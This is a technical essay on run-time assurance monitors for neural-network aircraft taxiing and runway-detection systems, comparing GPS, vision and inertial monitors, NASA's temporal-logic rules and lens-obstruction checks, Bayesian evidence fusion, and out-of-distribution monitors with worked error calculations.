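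The comparison still misses errors that are small or shared. A 5° bias in one sensor stays below the 5.5° limit. The two stuck sensors on the XL Airways aircraft differed by only 0.4°, so they would have passed too. If both 737 sensors stuck at similarly high angles, MCAS could lower the nose when it shouldn't, but only once. Limiting what a function can command therefore helps even when the monitor finds no fault.

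## Choosing among satellite, camera and inertial monitors during taxi

An aircraft taxiing along a runway can brake when its sensor data become doubtful. In 2020 the avionics company Collins Aerospace demonstrated a monitoring system that relies on this. A neural network estimates the centreline's position from camera images to guide the steering, while separate monitors estimate the aircraft's position in other ways. If the aircraft gets too close to the runway's edge, the system slows or stops it.

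Collins Aerospace developed the system with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. The work was part of the first phase of Assured Autonomy, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA on the safety of vehicles with machine-learning components. The team used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. Solar Daily's *Progressing towards assuredly safer autonomous systems* (2020) reports that the groups working with Boeing tested their tools in the X-Plane flight simulator and on a small test aircraft.

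Boeing (2025) describes tests of automated taxiing at a NASA facility, in which a single-engine Cessna taxied on digital commands from a nearby trailer with the pilots' hands largely off the controls. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* reports that Boeing has also demonstrated machine-learning taxi systems in a joint project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which aims to establish requirements for such systems.

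### How the steering network fails

TaxiNet, Boeing's research network from the same DARPA programme, illustrates the errors a taxi monitor has to catch. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, researchers from Berkeley and Boeing simulated more than 4,000 runs of 30 seconds each. The aircraft started up to 8 m from the centreline and up to 30° off its direction. It had ten seconds to come within 1.5 m of the line and then had to stay there. It succeeded in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway in 9.1%. When the researchers repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates, the controller always succeeded, so the network caused all the failures.

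Many of the failures depended on the light. TaxiNet worked well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning. On clear afternoons its performance fluctuated as the aircraft's shadow moved across the image, and the fluctuations disappeared when the researchers turned off shadows in the simulator. The network also steered the aircraft off the runway between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along it, where a crossing runway interrupts the painted markings.

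Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to between 82% and 83%. Another version, trained with extra images from the intersection and the start of the runway, reached 86%, and the aircraft left the runway in only 0.5% of runs. But the aircraft still typically strayed several metres from the line at the intersection.

### The four monitors

Cofer describes three monitors that estimate the cross-track error and a fourth that checks the network's input.

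The GPS monitor is the preferred source. It doesn't use the receiver's position directly but adds up its velocity:

e(t) = e₀ + ∫ v sin θ dt

Here e₀ is the initial cross-track error, *v* is the ground speed and θ is the angle between the direction of travel and the runway. Cofer doesn't explain the choice of velocity, but accuracy is a plausible reason. A receiver can measure velocity to within a few centimetres per second from the Doppler shift of the satellite signals, whereas its position can easily be off by a metre or more, which is most of Boeing's 1.5 m allowance.

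The computer vision monitor uses conventional edge and pattern detection to look for the painted centreline. The selector uses this monitor when GPS is unavailable or when the GPS estimate has a larger error than the vision estimate. The vision estimate also resets the GPS monitor, giving it a new starting value e₀.

The inertial monitor integrates acceleration, starting from the best available estimate from GPS and vision. The selector uses this monitor only when both GPS and vision are unavailable.

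The fourth monitor checks whether the current image resembles the network's training data. It does not estimate position, and is meant to let the aircraft recover from a temporary slowdown or stop. If the network was trained only on morning images, the aircraft could remain stationary all afternoon because the images would stay unfamiliar. A familiar image also doesn't guarantee a correct estimate. TaxiNet failed even at favourable times of day and positions on the runway, for example when the aircraft started at an extreme angle.

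### NORMAL, SLOW and HALT

A contingency manager takes the selected cross-track error and issues one of three commands. Under NORMAL, the network guides the aircraft without intervention. The manager commands SLOW when the aircraft has moved too far to one side and HALT when it has moved farther still. It also uses stored braking profiles to predict where the aircraft would come to rest, and commands SLOW or HALT if that point is unsafe.

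SLOW greatly shortens the stopping distance. In the earlier example, an aircraft at 10 m/s with a heading error of 2° needed 30 m to stop and drifted about 1 m sideways. At 5 m/s, with the same half-second reaction time and braking, it needs less than 9 m and drifts 0.3 m. The manager can therefore let a slow aircraft get closer to the edge before stopping it, which reduces unnecessary stops on the runway.

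None of the three commands corrects the steering. Since TaxiNet's controller worked whenever it had true positions, a designer could instead have it steer using the selected monitor's position estimates. But the aircraft would then follow any error in those estimates, so a 3 m GPS error would put it 3 m from the centreline. Stopping requires only a rough position, so a much less accurate monitor is enough.

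### How quickly the estimates drift

Two of the monitors integrate a measurement, so their estimates drift. With a constant velocity error, the GPS estimate drifts in proportion to time, which is slower in the long run than the inertial estimate's drift. The table's values are based on a correct start, a GPS velocity error of 0.05 m/s and an inertial acceleration error of 0.01 m/s².

| Time since the start | GPS monitor | Inertial monitor |
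|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.25 m | 0.13 m |
| 10 s | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 20 s | 1.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 40 s | 2.0 m | 8.0 m |
| 60 s | 3.0 m | 18.0 m |

Small faults can produce errors of this size. At 10 m/s, a stored runway direction that is wrong by 0.3° adds a false sideways velocity of about 0.05 m/s. If an inertial system's tilt estimate is off by 0.06°, part of gravity appears as a sideways acceleration of 0.01 m/s². An error in the runway direction, like one in the surveyed centreline, would affect the satellite and inertial monitors but not the vision monitor.

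A selector that stored one fixed accuracy for each monitor would soon choose badly. If it rated GPS at 0.5 m and vision at 0.7 m, it would still choose GPS after a minute, when GPS was off by 3 m. It needs an error bound for each integrating monitor that starts from the error of the last fix and grows:

E_GPS(t) = E₀ + 0.05*t*

E_inertial(t) = E₀ + V₀*t* + 0.005*t*²

V₀ is the error in the inertial monitor's starting velocity. If GPS starts with an error of 0.2 m and vision is accurate to 0.5 m, vision becomes more accurate after six seconds. If the GPS monitor is then reset using the vision estimate, its new starting error, E₀, is vision's 0.5 m. After that, GPS is unlikely to be more accurate than vision while the line stays clearly visible, so it is mainly useful for maintaining the estimate where the line is missing.

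The intersection where TaxiNet failed is about 150 m long, so an aircraft at 10 m/s crosses it in 15 seconds. In that time, the GPS error bound grows from 0.5 m to 1.25 m, and the inertial error bound grows to 1.6 m, provided that the starting velocity was right. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* uses a limit of 2 m on either side of the centreline. With a GPS error bound of 1.25 m, the measured position must be within 0.75 m of the centreline to confirm that the aircraft is inside that limit.

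Cofer expects SLOW to give the network time to improve its estimate and the monitor time to reduce its uncertainty. That makes sense for the vision monitor, which receives more images of each stretch of runway at lower speed. Slowing down can make the other two monitors less accurate. If the aircraft crosses the same intersection at 5 m/s, the crossing takes 30 seconds and the inertial drift rises from 1.1 m to 4.5 m. A complete stop avoids this problem, because the software can use the wheel sensors to confirm that the velocity is zero and pause the integration.

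### Tests with poorly trained networks

To simulate unsafe behaviour, the Collins team used badly trained networks. They trained one on morning images only and ran it at 16:00, first without the monitors and then with them. They trained another on afternoon images only and ran it at 12:00, and the system commanded SLOW and HALT based on the predicted cross-track error. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened to maintain safety in both cases.

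He gives no cross-track errors, stopping distances or numbers of runs. In the abstract of its conference paper *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), the team claims that the architecture maintained safety despite defects in the network, but gives no measurements. The abstract of *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) mentions only the demonstration. The team aimed to keep the aircraft on the runway and to minimise unnecessary stops, but readers can't judge how well it met the second goal without a count of the stops.

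In both tests, the fault was in the network. Cofer describes no run with a faulty GPS receiver, a dirty camera or a line detector following the wrong line. The tests therefore support the claim that working monitors can catch a faulty network, but they don't show how the selector handles a faulty monitor.

### What the team proved

The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that each program meets its specification. A formal specification defines the required behaviour in logic. For instance, it might require the selector to choose the inertial estimate when that estimate is available and GPS and vision are not. A proof covers every combination of inputs that the specification allows, which testing rarely can.

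The team also modelled the whole architecture and checked it with a tool called AGREE. Each component has a contract that states what it assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. AGREE checks whether the contracts are compatible and imply the properties that the whole system should have. The team used another tool, Resolute, to assemble an assurance case, a structured argument that links safety claims to evidence such as the proofs from AGREE.

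These methods can't establish that a monitor's stated confidence is accurate. For example, the line detector might follow a seam in the pavement 3 m from the centreline and report an estimated error of 0.3 m. If every other monitor reports a larger error, the selector chooses the vision estimate, as its specification requires, and the proof remains valid even though the position is wrong by 3 m.

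Cofer says that the monitors use traditional algorithms that are verified or at least verifiable. Verification can show that the line detector's code does what its designers intended, but the seam would be a problem even if the code had no flaws. Engineers have to check whether the reported errors are realistic by comparing them with measured positions on many runways and in different weather and light. The US report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, which assesses run-time assurance among other techniques, also calls for better methods to manage the uncertainties of machine-learning models.

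### One camera for the network and its monitor

Cofer's diagram of the system shows a GPS receiver, an inertial system and only one camera, so the vision monitor almost certainly uses the same images as the network. The monitor and the network use different algorithms, which helps when an error comes from the network's training but not when the camera is at fault.

The most dangerous camera fault leaves the picture clear. If mud covers the lens, the line detector finds no line and the selector can use GPS instead. But if the camera twists on its mount, the line stays sharp and appears in the wrong place. A twist of 5° moves the line by about 1.7 m at a point 20 m ahead. Because the stored calibration no longer matches the camera, both the network and the vision monitor can misplace the line by a similar amount.

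The reset can then spread the error. Take an aircraft on the centreline whose camera has just twisted, so that the network and the vision monitor both report a cross-track error of 2 m:

1. The GPS monitor still reports about 0 m, but its error bound has grown since the last reset. The vision monitor reports a smaller error, so the selector chooses vision.
2. The vision estimate resets the GPS monitor, which now also reports 2 m.
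3. If the inertial monitor starts from either estimate, it reports 2 m as well.
4. The controller steers until the network reports zero. The aircraft is now 2 m on the other side of the centreline, and all the sources agree that it is on the line.

Just before the reset, GPS and vision disagreed by 2 m, which gave the system its best chance to find the fault. Cofer mentions no check at this point, but one would be easy to add. If the GPS error was at most 0.5 m at the last reset ten seconds earlier, has grown by at most 0.5 m since, and the vision error is at most 0.5 m, then normal errors can explain a difference of up to 1.5 m. The system should therefore refuse a reset of 2 m and slow the aircraft until it can resolve the conflict.

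A gradual drift in the camera's position estimate would still pass this test. If the estimate shifts by 0.1 m every second and resets the GPS estimate each time, no single correction looks suspicious. After 20 seconds, though, the corrections add up to 2 m in one direction, which implies a velocity error of 0.1 m/s, twice what the designer allowed for GPS. The monitor should therefore record past corrections or run a second GPS estimate that the camera never resets.

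Solar Daily reports that during the live aircraft tests, the programme's methods detected noise in the camera feed or an obstruction and stopped the aircraft. The article jointly credits teams from Berkeley, Collins and SGT, a NASA contractor, so the result isn't evidence for the Collins monitors alone. The result also concerns visibly degraded images, not clear images from a misaligned camera. NASA's taxi monitor, described in the next section, has a separate check for an obstructed lens.

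The Collins reset is in one respect safer than an arrangement in Boeing's patent *Aircraft positioning on a taxiway* (2021), where the neural network's cross-track error can be used to adjust the GPS position. A monitor that used this adjusted position would be comparing the network partly with itself. The Collins correction comes from the conventional line detector, so a training fault in the network doesn't affect the GPS position.

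### Selecting one source or averaging them all

The Collins selector uses one position estimate at a time. Averaging all the estimates would include the inertial system's drift. For example, a minute after the last reset, with the aircraft on the centreline, the errors might be zero for vision, 3 m for GPS and 18 m for the inertial system. The average would then be 7 m off the centreline, while the selector would give the correct position if it chose vision.

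Weighting each source in the average by its uncertainty makes the comparison less one-sided. With standard deviations of 0.5, 3 and 18 m, the inverse-variance average is off by 0.09 m. If all three standard deviations had stayed at 0.5 m since the last reset, the average would again be off by 7 m. Both methods therefore need uncertainty estimates that grow with the drift.

Resets cause another problem for averaging because the GPS and vision estimates contain the same error immediately afterward. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, treating them as independent would give their average a standard deviation of 0.35 m, although the second estimate has added no information. Mid-value selection, the voting method on the A330, has the same problem if vision has supplied the starting values for both GPS and the inertial monitor, because the three estimates are then not independent.

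Selection is also easier to specify and prove, and engineers can trace each command to one source, but the estimate can jump when the selector changes sources. If GPS reads 1.8 m and vision reads 0.6 m, switching between them could cancel a SLOW command, and switching back could restore it. Neither selection nor averaging deals well with a source that reports high accuracy when it is wrong. In the earlier example of a camera that was 3 m off but reported half-metre accuracy, the weighted average was off by 2.6 m, and a selector would have been off by 3 m.

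A Kalman filter can make better use of the vision estimates than a simple reset. If GPS drifts by 1 m relative to the painted line in 20 seconds, the filter can estimate a velocity error of 0.05 m/s and subtract it from then on. The Collins reset, as Cofer describes it, corrects only the position, so the same drift starts again. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* notes that Kalman filters assume errors with a mean of zero, so the designer has to add the velocity error as a separate quantity to estimate. A slowly slipping camera would also cause the filter to estimate a false velocity error.

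The same paper, by researchers at NASA contractor KBR, combines evidence differently for a similar taxiing network. Their model divides the runway's width into nine intervals and calculates the probability that the aircraft is in each. It uses the network's estimates, a separate image classifier made of 280 decision trees, and a check for unusual images. It can also predict the position about two seconds ahead, the time the aircraft would need to leave the runway after crossing the 2 m limit. If the probability of being outside that limit reaches 30%, the model no longer classifies the taxiing as safe. The software turns the result into a command to continue, slow down or stop.

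Unlike the Collins presentation, this paper compares its monitor's outputs with the aircraft's true positions in simulation. The table shows how often the network's estimate alone and the combined model correctly classified the aircraft as outside or inside the 2 m limit.

| Network's training images | Test conditions | Outside: network / model | Inside: network / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | Clear, 07:30 | 95% / 100% | 85% / 100% |
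| Afternoon | Clear, 10:15 | 87% / 100% | 83% / 100% |
| Afternoon | Overcast, 07:30 | 85% / 100% | 87% / 100% |
| Clear weather | Overcast, 12:15 | 1% / 99% | 100% / 80% |
| Clear weather | Clear, 11:45 | 20% / 80% | 100% / 98% |

In cloudy conditions, the network trained in clear weather almost never recognised that the aircraft was outside the limit. The combined model caught 99% of these violations, but it also judged one in five safe positions to be unsafe, which would cause unnecessary stops. At 11:45 in clear weather, it missed a fifth of the violations. The researchers built the model from about 37,000 simulated images and acknowledge that their validation was not exhaustive.

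All of the model's measurements come from the camera, so a twisted camera mount could mislead both the network and the decision trees. The check for unusual images might not detect the problem if the picture looked normal. Adding GPS velocity would give the model a measurement that doesn't depend on the camera, as long as the camera isn't also used to reset the GPS estimate.

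## Logical rules and a lens-obstruction check during taxi

The Collins system relies mainly on comparing position estimates, but a monitor can also check for suspicious behaviour in the network's outputs and for camera faults. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes such a monitor for the same taxiing task. The researchers work at NASA's Ames Research Center, Boeing and KBR, an Ames contractor.

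The monitor combines two tools. SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI) runs simulations during development to find the conditions in which the steering system fails. R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit) runs on the aircraft and checks rules about how signals behave over time. Developers use the SYSAI results to set the limits in the R2U2 rules. If the aircraft breaks an important rule, a switch replaces the network with a fallback. The fallback could be dead reckoning, which estimates the position from the speed and direction since the last known point, or a stop followed by a call to a remote operator.

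The 2022 version reads these signals:

| Signal | Source | Independent of the camera? |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-track error and heading error | Neural network | No |
| Image brightness, contrast and blockage | Image processing | No |
| Front-wheel speed and steering angle | Aircraft | Yes |
| Time of day, aircraft mode, tracking on or off | Aircraft | Yes |
| Distance along the runway | Estimate | Depends on the method |

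The signals that don't depend on the camera give no sideways position. If the network steadily reports 0 m on a clear image while the aircraft is 3 m from the centreline, all of these signals can look normal.

The wheel speed can still expose a sudden error. At 5 m/s with a heading error of 2°, the cross-track error should change by about 0.17 m each second. If the network's estimate jumps by 2 m in a second, at least one of its two outputs is wrong. A constant error of 3 m would pass this check because it doesn't affect the rate of change. He and colleagues note that a more realistic study would add GPS and runway maps.

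### Finding the failures in advance

SYSAI tests the network, the controller and the simulated aircraft together. It chooses a set of starting conditions, runs the system in the X-Plane flight simulator and records the result, such as the largest cross-track error. It uses these results to build a statistical model that predicts the results under untested conditions. For the next run, it chooses conditions that should improve the model most, especially near the boundary between success and failure.

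This selection matters because each run takes about three minutes. Testing ten starting positions, ten headings and ten times of day in every combination would take 1,000 runs, or 50 hours. Adding a hundred possible positions for a spot of dirt would raise the total to 100,000 runs, or nearly seven months.

In one experiment, SYSAI varied the aircraft's starting position and heading at 9 a.m. and counted a run as successful if the cross-track error stayed below a threshold. Almost no runs succeeded with a threshold of 30 feet, about half succeeded with 40 feet, and all succeeded with 50 feet. Runs that started to the left of the centreline succeeded much more often than those that started to the right. He and colleagues suggest using this result to examine the training data, the camera's position and the controller.

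The 40-foot threshold is about 12 m, eight times Boeing's 1.5 m limit. A successful run therefore shows only that the aircraft avoided a very large deviation, not that it tracked the centreline well.

The researchers then varied the time of day, keeping the same threshold. The success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. and dropped sharply outside those hours. Early-morning images were darker than the training images, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's shadow had changed the scene. TaxiNet had trouble with the same two conditions in the Berkeley and Boeing simulations.

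A later version of the monitor allows the system to operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. local time. Clock time indicates the light only roughly, because the sun's height at a given hour depends on the season and the location. A rule based on the sun's angle would work better for other dates and airports, and the brightness signal could detect a dark image directly.

SYSAI can also describe a safe region in which the limit on one quantity depends on another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safe starting conditions form an ellipse:

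(e₀ / 8 m)² + (θ₀ / 10°)² < 1

Here e₀ is the starting cross-track error and θ₀ is the starting heading error. A start at 6 m and 8° is unsafe but would satisfy separate limits of 8 m and 10°. Its sum is 0.56 + 0.64 = 1.2, so it lies outside the ellipse.

### Rules over time

R2U2 first filters the signals and turns them into true-or-false conditions, such as "the heading error exceeds 10°". It then checks rules written in temporal logic, a notation for stating when conditions must hold and for how long. It typically does this once or ten times a second.

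One rule limits the network's heading error to between −10° and 10° but allows brief departures. The rule is broken only when the error has stayed outside this range for the past two seconds. At ten readings a second, a single reading of 40° therefore does not break it.

This rule could miss repeated short spikes, like those on Qantas 72. He and colleagues give an example rule that covers this case by allowing no more than three brief excursions in 20 seconds.

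Another rule raises an alarm if a large heading error persists for about ten seconds. The timer starts when the error exceeds 10° and clears when the error falls to 8° or less, so small fluctuations around 10° do not repeatedly reset it.

The published formula doesn't quite match this description. It requires the error, at every moment, to stay above 10° until it falls to 8° or less, which must happen within nine seconds. An error of 9° meets neither condition, so under the standard definition of "until" the formula would raise an alarm at once, even if the aircraft were turning back towards the centreline. A corrected rule would require the error to fall to 8° or less within nine seconds whenever it exceeds 10°. Schumann, Rozier and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Real-time, On-board, Hardware-supported Sensor and Software Health Management*, warn that large formulas are tricky to write and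 need debugging.

The aircraft also keeps moving during the ten-second delay. At 5 m/s, the upper speed limit in one of the example rules, an aircraft pointing 10° away from the centreline moves 8.7 m sideways in that time. On a runway 45 m wide, it would still be on the pavement if it started on the centreline, but not if it started 15 m to the side.

A later rule combines position and heading. If the aircraft is near the right edge, it must not point farther right for more than ten seconds, and a matching rule covers the left edge. The aircraft can keep moving toward the edge during that delay, so the designer has to set the position limit far enough inside the runway. Both rules use the network's own estimates, so they can't protect an aircraft that is near the edge when the network's estimate puts it on the centreline.

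Some rules concern future events, for example that the aircraft should be near the end of the runway four to five minutes after it starts. The tool gives a verdict of true, false or maybe at every time step (Rozier and Schumann, 2017, *R2U2*). Here the verdict stays at "maybe" until the aircraft meets the requirement or the time runs out. Other parts of the aircraft's software can use this intermediate verdict to act before the deadline.

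### Dirt on the lens

Dirt or an insect on the lens hides part of the image, and the effect on the network depends on which part. In simulations, He and colleagues represented the dirt as a black square and used SYSAI to map where it made the steering system fail. In many parts of the image, the square made no difference. The dangerous regions were near the horizon and close to the front wheel, where the researchers suspect the network detects the centreline or other markings.

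During operation, the monitor uses this map as follows:

1. A conventional image-processing algorithm looks for obstructions and marks each part of the image as blocked or clear.
2. R2U2 compares the blocked parts with the map of dangerous regions.
3. It calculates a risk value by adding up the obstructions, weighted by the danger of the regions they cover, and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold.
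4. Rules check whether the high risk persists and whether something else could explain it. Darkness, for example, should not set off the obstruction alarm.
5. The monitor merges the result with the verdicts of its other rules and sends a final verdict to the switch.

For example, suppose an obstruction counts 0 in a harmless region, 1 in a region of considerable risk and 3 in one of high risk, and the threshold is 2. Three spots in a harmless part of the sky total 0, so the aircraft continues. One spot near the front wheel totals 3, and if the spot persists, the monitor can switch to the fallback.

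A monitor that reacted to every spot of a certain size would raise many false alarms, because most spots do not stop the network from working. If the dangerous regions covered a tenth of the image and dirt landed at random, about nine in ten alarms would be unnecessary. The map removes these alarms, and the persistence check removes others, such as those caused by an insect that soon leaves. The persistence check can also help separate dirt from dark patches on the runway, because a patch moves through the image as the aircraft rolls forward while dirt stays in place.

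The benefit depends on the accuracy of the map. A smear or a water drop can distort the image without turning it black, so a detector that looks for dark areas might miss it. Two spots together might also do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. The dangerous regions depend on the network's training, so the map applies only to the network that SYSAI tested, and developers would need a new map after retraining it. An obstruction detector also can't detect a twisted camera mount, the fault that could mislead the Collins system, because nothing blocks the lens.

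### A second network and a GPS position

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2023) describes a monitor that switches between two networks. The first performs better overall but fails when there is dirt on certain parts of the lens. The second is less sensitive to dirt. The monitor switches to the second network when it finds dirt on those parts, and to a conventional fallback if neither network meets the requirements.

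Switching too often could make the steering unstable. In one example, the monitor may select the second network only if the following conditions hold:

- The centreline-tracking system is on.
- The second network has been inactive for the past 20 seconds.
- The local time is after 11 a.m.
- The image has been too blurred for at least ten seconds.

He and Schumann argue that the monitor provides assurance that the newly selected network will perform safely, although nobody has verified the network itself. That assurance is only as reliable as the simulations on which the selection rules are based, and both networks still depend on the wing camera.

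He and Schumann published a longer version under the same title in 2024. It includes rules that choose a network based on the reported cross-track error, because each network is more accurate on one side of the centreline. That error comes from the networks themselves. For example, if the second network is active and reports −1 m when the aircraft is really at +6 m, where the first network would be more accurate, the rule keeps the second network active. An independent position measurement would avoid this problem.

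The 2024 version adds a navigation source, such as GPS, but the researchers treat its measurements as unverified. The monitor gets the aircraft's starting position and its speed along the runway from this source. When tracking begins, one rule compares the network's cross-track and heading estimates with the starting position and heading from navigation, and another requires the aircraft to be stationary. If the network's estimates disagree with the navigation data, the aircraft can stay where it is.

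This comparison could reveal a camera that had twisted before taxiing began. But it happens only at the start, and the listed rules include no later comparison between the network's cross-track error and a GPS position. R2U2 itself doesn't rule out such a check. Schumann, Moosbrugger and Rozier's *R2U2* describes a version designed to monitor GPS inputs continuously to detect security threats to unmanned aircraft.

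The 2022 study did not use GPS, a Kalman filter, or R2U2's ability to combine evidence by probability. The 2023 paper suggests using Kalman filters to predict when the aircraft will enter an unsafe state but reports no test of this. The requirements listed in the 2024 version are all logical rules that give verdicts without probabilities.

The three papers also don't report how often the complete monitor would catch a failure or stop a healthy aircraft. Their simulations only show how the steering system performs in different conditions. In *SYSAI for System Health Management*, He and Schumann warn that false alarms and missed faults in a diagnosis system can both lead to the loss of a vehicle. To measure the taxi monitor's detection and false-alarm rates, researchers could place dirt at random positions in many simulated runs and compare the monitor's outputs with what the aircraft does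 when the network stays in control.

### Combining verdicts by probability

The 2022 monitor combines its verdicts using logical operators such as "and" and "or". R2U2 can instead use a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes to their effects and assigns each link a probability. R2U2 uses the network to calculate how likely each possible cause is from the observed effects.

Schumann and colleagues used a probabilistic model to diagnose the altimeters on NASA's unmanned Swift aircraft. The model assumes a 70% probability that the laser altimeter is healthy and a 90% probability that the barometric altimeter is. It also assumes that a healthy altimeter always shows correctly whether the aircraft is climbing or descending, while a failed one is right half the time.

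If the laser altimeter shows a descent, the barometric one shows a climb and the inertial sensors are undecided, these figures imply a 19% probability that the laser altimeter is healthy and a 73% probability that the barometric one is. The difference comes entirely from the assumed reliabilities, since the model otherwise treats the two altimeters alike. If the inertial sensors also indicate a climb, the probabilities become 3% and 91%. The method also detected a real laser altimeter failure in data from a flight.

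For taxiing, a Bayesian network could combine the obstruction rule with a comparison between the camera and GPS. The following calculation is illustrative, and all its probabilities are invented. Suppose that the neural network's estimate is unreliable 1% of the time, and that the two checks raise alarms at these rates:

| Check | Alarm if the estimate is unreliable | Alarm if it is reliable |
|---|---|---|
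| Obstruction rule | 30% | 1% |
| GPS comparison | 60% | 3% |

The initial odds that the estimate is unreliable are 1 to 99. An obstruction alarm is 30 times as likely when the estimate is unreliable, so it multiplies the odds by 30. A GPS alarm multiplies them by 60/3 = 20. If the two alarms are independent once the state of the estimate is known, together they give

odds = (1/99) × 30 × 20 ≈ 6.1

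which is a probability of 6.1/7.1, or about 86%. The absence of an alarm also counts as evidence and lowers the odds. If GPS agrees with the camera, for example, the factor is 40/97, or about 0.41.

| Obstruction rule | GPS comparison | Probability that the estimate is unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | 0.3% |
| Alarm | No alarm | 11% |
| No alarm | Alarm | 12% |
| Alarm | Alarm | 86% |

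A monitor that combined the alarms with "or" would treat the last three rows alike. With "and", it would ignore the two middle rows. Using the probabilities, it could slow the aircraft at 10% and stop it at 50%. The persistence rules would still be useful, because the Bayesian networks in R2U2 evaluate only one moment at a time.

The result depends heavily on the initial probability, which nobody knows reliably for unfamiliar conditions. If the estimate were unreliable 0.1% of the time instead of 1%, two alarms would raise the probability to 38%, and the monitor would slow the aircraft instead of stopping it.

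Alarms with a common cause would also distort the calculation. Suppose mud on the lens sets off both the obstruction rule and an image-brightness rule, and that a brightness alarm on its own would also multiply the odds by 30. The obstruction alarm alone gives a probability of 23%. Treating the brightness alarm as independent would raise this to 90%, even though the same mud caused both alarms. To prevent this, the designer can add "camera blocked" to the Bayesian network as a cause of both alarms. The second alarm then adds little once the first has made a blockage likely.

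## Monitors that use only the image and the network

NASA's obstruction check tests for one camera fault. A more general monitor would evaluate any image, or the network's response to it, without using another sensor. The benefit of adding GPS or inertial data depends on how well such monitors work.

In April 2026, Dario and colleagues compared three monitors for a network that finds the runway during landing. They sort monitors by what each one examines:

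- An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the aircraft is in the conditions for which its designers built the system.
- An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether the image resembles the training images, without looking at the network.
- An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor looks for signs of failure in the network's activations or outputs.

The ODD monitor accepts an image only if the aircraft is in a cone-shaped region in front of the runway, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out, and within set limits of roll, pitch and yaw. Checking these conditions on a real aircraft would require GPS and inertial sensors, so only the other two monitors work from the image and the network alone.

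The OOD monitor calculates each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges, and entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values are. It rejects the image if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all the training images.

The OMS monitor uses activations from the last layer before the output. During development, it collects the activations that led to correct detections, groups similar ones and records the range of each activation value in each group. In operation, it rejects a detection if its activations don't fit the recorded ranges of any group.

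### Results on ordinary runway images

The images came from LARD, a public dataset of runway approaches. Dario and colleagues trained a small object detector to draw a box around the runway, using 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. They counted a detection as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered. By this standard, the detector got 20.2% of the images wrong.

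The standard shows whether the network has found the runway, but not whether the aircraft could compute an accurate position from the detection. A box 40 pixels wide could be 7 pixels too far to one side and still count as correct. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) warn that errors of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres.

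The study uses three measures. Safety gain is the share of all images that the network got wrong and the monitor rejected. Residual hazard is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor accepted. Availability cost is the share that the network got right and the monitor rejected. The table gives each measure per 1,000 images. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how many of the accepted images the network got wrong.

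| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| OMS | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| OOD and OMS | 71 | 131 | 202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught almost half the errors. Their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement each other. But monitors that rejected images at random would also catch some errors, and their combined gain would also be close to the sum of their separate gains.

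The OOD monitor was hardly better than that. It rejected 20% of the images the network got wrong and 19% of those it got right. The OMS monitor was more selective, rejecting 20% of the images the network got wrong and 8% of those it got right. Using all three monitors halves the number of wrong outputs that get through, but it also discards 39% of the correct ones, so the remaining outputs are only slightly more reliable. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is too low for safety-critical use.

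### Results on corrupted images

The researchers then added five kinds of corruption to the test images at three levels of severity. At the highest level, the OOD and OMS monitors rejected these shares of the wrong and right images:

| Corruption | Network wrong | OOD rejects: wrong / right | OMS rejects: wrong / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 61% | 100% / 100% | 34% / 25% |
| Defocus blur | 62% | 100% / 100% | 21% / 40% |
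| Fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Frosted blur | 41% | 70% / 73% | 20% / 18% |
| Random noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The OOD monitor now missed few errors because it rejected nearly every image. That is reasonable for heavy noise, where the network was wrong on 82% of the images. In heavy fog, however, the network was right on 71% of them, and the monitor rejected almost all of these too. It also missed 85% of the errors at the medium level of frosted blur, presumably because this blur changes the four properties very little.

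The OMS monitor did worse than chance on heavy noise, rejecting 46% of the images the network got right and only 6% of those it got wrong. This is possibly because the monitor examines the activations behind each detection, so it may have nothing to examine when noise keeps the network from finding any runway. Dario and colleagues recommend using the OOD monitor first to remove clearly abnormal images, then the OMS monitor for the rest.

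### Unusual images and wrong outputs

The network can produce a correct output for an unusual image, as it did for some foggy images, and a wrong output for an ordinary one.

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) describes simulated taxiing with TaxiNet at Grant County International Airport. On a clear morning, the network misidentified a marking at the side of the runway as the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. At night, the aircraft taxied successfully from the same starting position because the marking was too dark to see. A monitor trained only on daytime images would accept the morning image and reject the night one, although the network failed only in the morning.

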